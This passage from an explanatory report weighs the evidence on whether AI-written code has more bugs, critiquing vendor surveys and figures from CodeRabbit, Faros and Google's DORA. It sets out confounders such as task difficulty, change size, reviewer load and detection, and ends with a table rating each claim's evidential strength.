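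The null result is reassuring about AI assistants used by a person who shapes the code as it is written. It is much weaker evidence about a program like Carlini's compiler, where agents wrote 100,000 lines that no person had to understand. The experiments in the previous section did test code written entirely by agents, but they had agents rather than people maintain it.

### Surveys and reports from vendors

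An October 2026 survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes found that agents had sped up coding but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining the code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Coleman Parkes conducted the survey for Undo, which sells AI-powered tools for finding the causes of bugs.

A survey can establish that people have this experience, which fits the evidence on code review. But someone would have to count failures to establish that failure rates rose, as the headline claims. Undo also has an interest in the answer, since companies that believe debugging is their bottleneck are likely customers.

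The most widely repeated figure comes from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In late 2025, it compared 320 pull requests written partly by AI with 150 written by people alone, all from open-source projects. The pull requests involving AI had 1.7 times as many review findings.

Others have repeated the figure in more alarming terms. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites it as 1.7 times more "issues", and the blog post *Why AI Code Has 1.7x More Bugs* (2026) says "bugs" in its title, though it describes the original measure correctly. A review finding may be a bug, but it may also be an unclear name or a missing comment. The comparison also covers only 470 pull requests, and the AI tools date from 2025.

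Another vendor, Faros, studied 10,000 developers. According to a summary by Modus Create, a consulting firm, teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, and had 9% more bugs per developer. If the task and pull request figures are also per developer, bugs fell by 10% per task and by 45% per pull request. It would be misleading to report either the 9% rise or the 45% fall alone as the change in code quality.

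Google's DORA research group surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research in which developers release more software with AI but work longer hours and fix more problems after release. Modus Create reports that Google found a link between AI adoption and less stable systems. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate this link. But the survey relies on people's answers about their own teams, and teams that adopt AI quickly may also be taking more risks in other ways.

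### How equally good code can have different bug rates

Suppose easy tasks cause a bug 2% of the time and hard tasks 10% of the time, whoever does them. A team gives its agents 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and gives its programmers the reverse. The agents cause 3.6 bugs per hundred tasks and the programmers 8.4, although they are equally good. If the team comes to trust its agents and gives them the hard tasks instead, the agents' bug rate will more than double without any change in the agents. Researchers could not assign tasks at random in any of the studies of open-source code, so differences in task difficulty may affect all of their results.

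Developers who choose to use AI also differ from those who don't. At the company with the doubling target, early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues even before they started using the tools. Comparing each developer with their own past removes that problem, but it doesn't account for other changes that happen at the same time, such as a rushed project that begins just as a developer starts using agents.

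Agents' changes also tend to be larger. In the 180 million repositories, 34% of AI commits added more than 100 lines, against 24% of human ones. A larger change has more places for a bug, so counting bugs per change makes agents look worse. Counting them per line instead can overcorrect. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Claude Code's pull requests had only slightly fewer follow-up commits than people's, but they were much longer, with a median of 495 lines against 52. Per hundred lines, the median was therefore 0.5 follow-up commits for Claude Code and 5.3 for people.

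Overloaded reviewers can raise the bug rate too. If reviewers used to catch 80% of bugs and now catch 60%, twice as many bugs reach users even if the code is no worse. At the company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Xia and Miller found that for each 10-point increase in the share of pull requests a project merged without review, the rate at which later commits altered agents' lines, relative to people's, was about 6% higher. They counted all alterations, not only bug fixes. The result is a reason to keep reviewing, but the six project characteristics they tested explain just 6% of the variation between projects, so skipped reviews don't explain most of it.

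Better detection also raises the count. The company's AI reviewers covered about 19% of pull requests before the target and 84% at the end. A team that counts every problem found in review would record many more after such a change, even if the code had improved.

### Why counts of recorded vulnerabilities mislead

Public records of security flaws have the same weakness, because they include only the flaws that someone has found. AI can speed up the search. In the verification project described earlier, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed in existing open-source libraries.

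Recorded flaws can rise suddenly because AI helps researchers find more of them, so a rise doesn't prove that AI-written code is full of flaws. Suppose a program that people wrote years ago contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws. If researchers find 20 of them one year and 45 the next because AI has improved their tools, the recorded number more than doubles although nobody has changed the code. Once programmers fix those flaws, the program is safer than before, even though the count rose.

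To judge AI-written code from these records, someone would have to trace each flaw to the commit that introduced it, check whether an agent wrote that commit, and compare the number of flaws agents introduced with the amount of agent-written code of the same age. Age matters because attackers and researchers have had longer to search old code. Until someone does this, the raw count can't show whether AI makes software more or less secure.

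### What the evidence supports

| Claim | Where it applies | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents increase code much more than finished work | Companies up to March 2026, and GitHub developers | Strong, from two large and independent datasets |
| Reviewers ask for changes more often after agents arrive | Companies up to March 2026 | Strong, but the cause is uncertain |
| AI tools make projects more complex | Open-source projects using the tools of 2024 and 2025 | Fairly strong for those tools |
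| Bug fixes alter agents' code more often than people's | Active open-source projects, May 2025 to May 2026 | Moderate, with a very uncertain size |
| Projects revert agents' changes more often | Open-source projects up to July 2025 | Not supported in general, and it varies by product |
| Heavy use of AI raises the number of bugs per change in companies | Company software | Unresolved, since reverts fell slightly at one company but reviewing also weakened |
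| People find AI-assisted code harder to extend | Code written by a person with AI help | Not supported, but experiments are few |

Almost all of this evidence predates the models that companies use now. The newest data end in May 2026, and agents have improved a lot since then, so current bug rates per change may well be lower. The total number of bugs could still rise if teams use better agents to make many more changes or do harder work.

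The claim that "AI code has 50% more bugs" is therefore too broad, even though Xia and Miller's result is close to that number. Their result supports only the narrower claim that, in active open-source projects during that year, later bug fixes changed agents' lines about one and a half times as often as people's. Nobody has published an equally direct comparison for private companies. A company could make one by randomly assigning suitable tasks to agents or people, keeping the same reviewers, and tracing every bug found in the next six months to the change that caused it. It would also need to record the hours spent on review and repair, because engineers may be keeping the bug rate low by spending their time catching the agents' mistakes.
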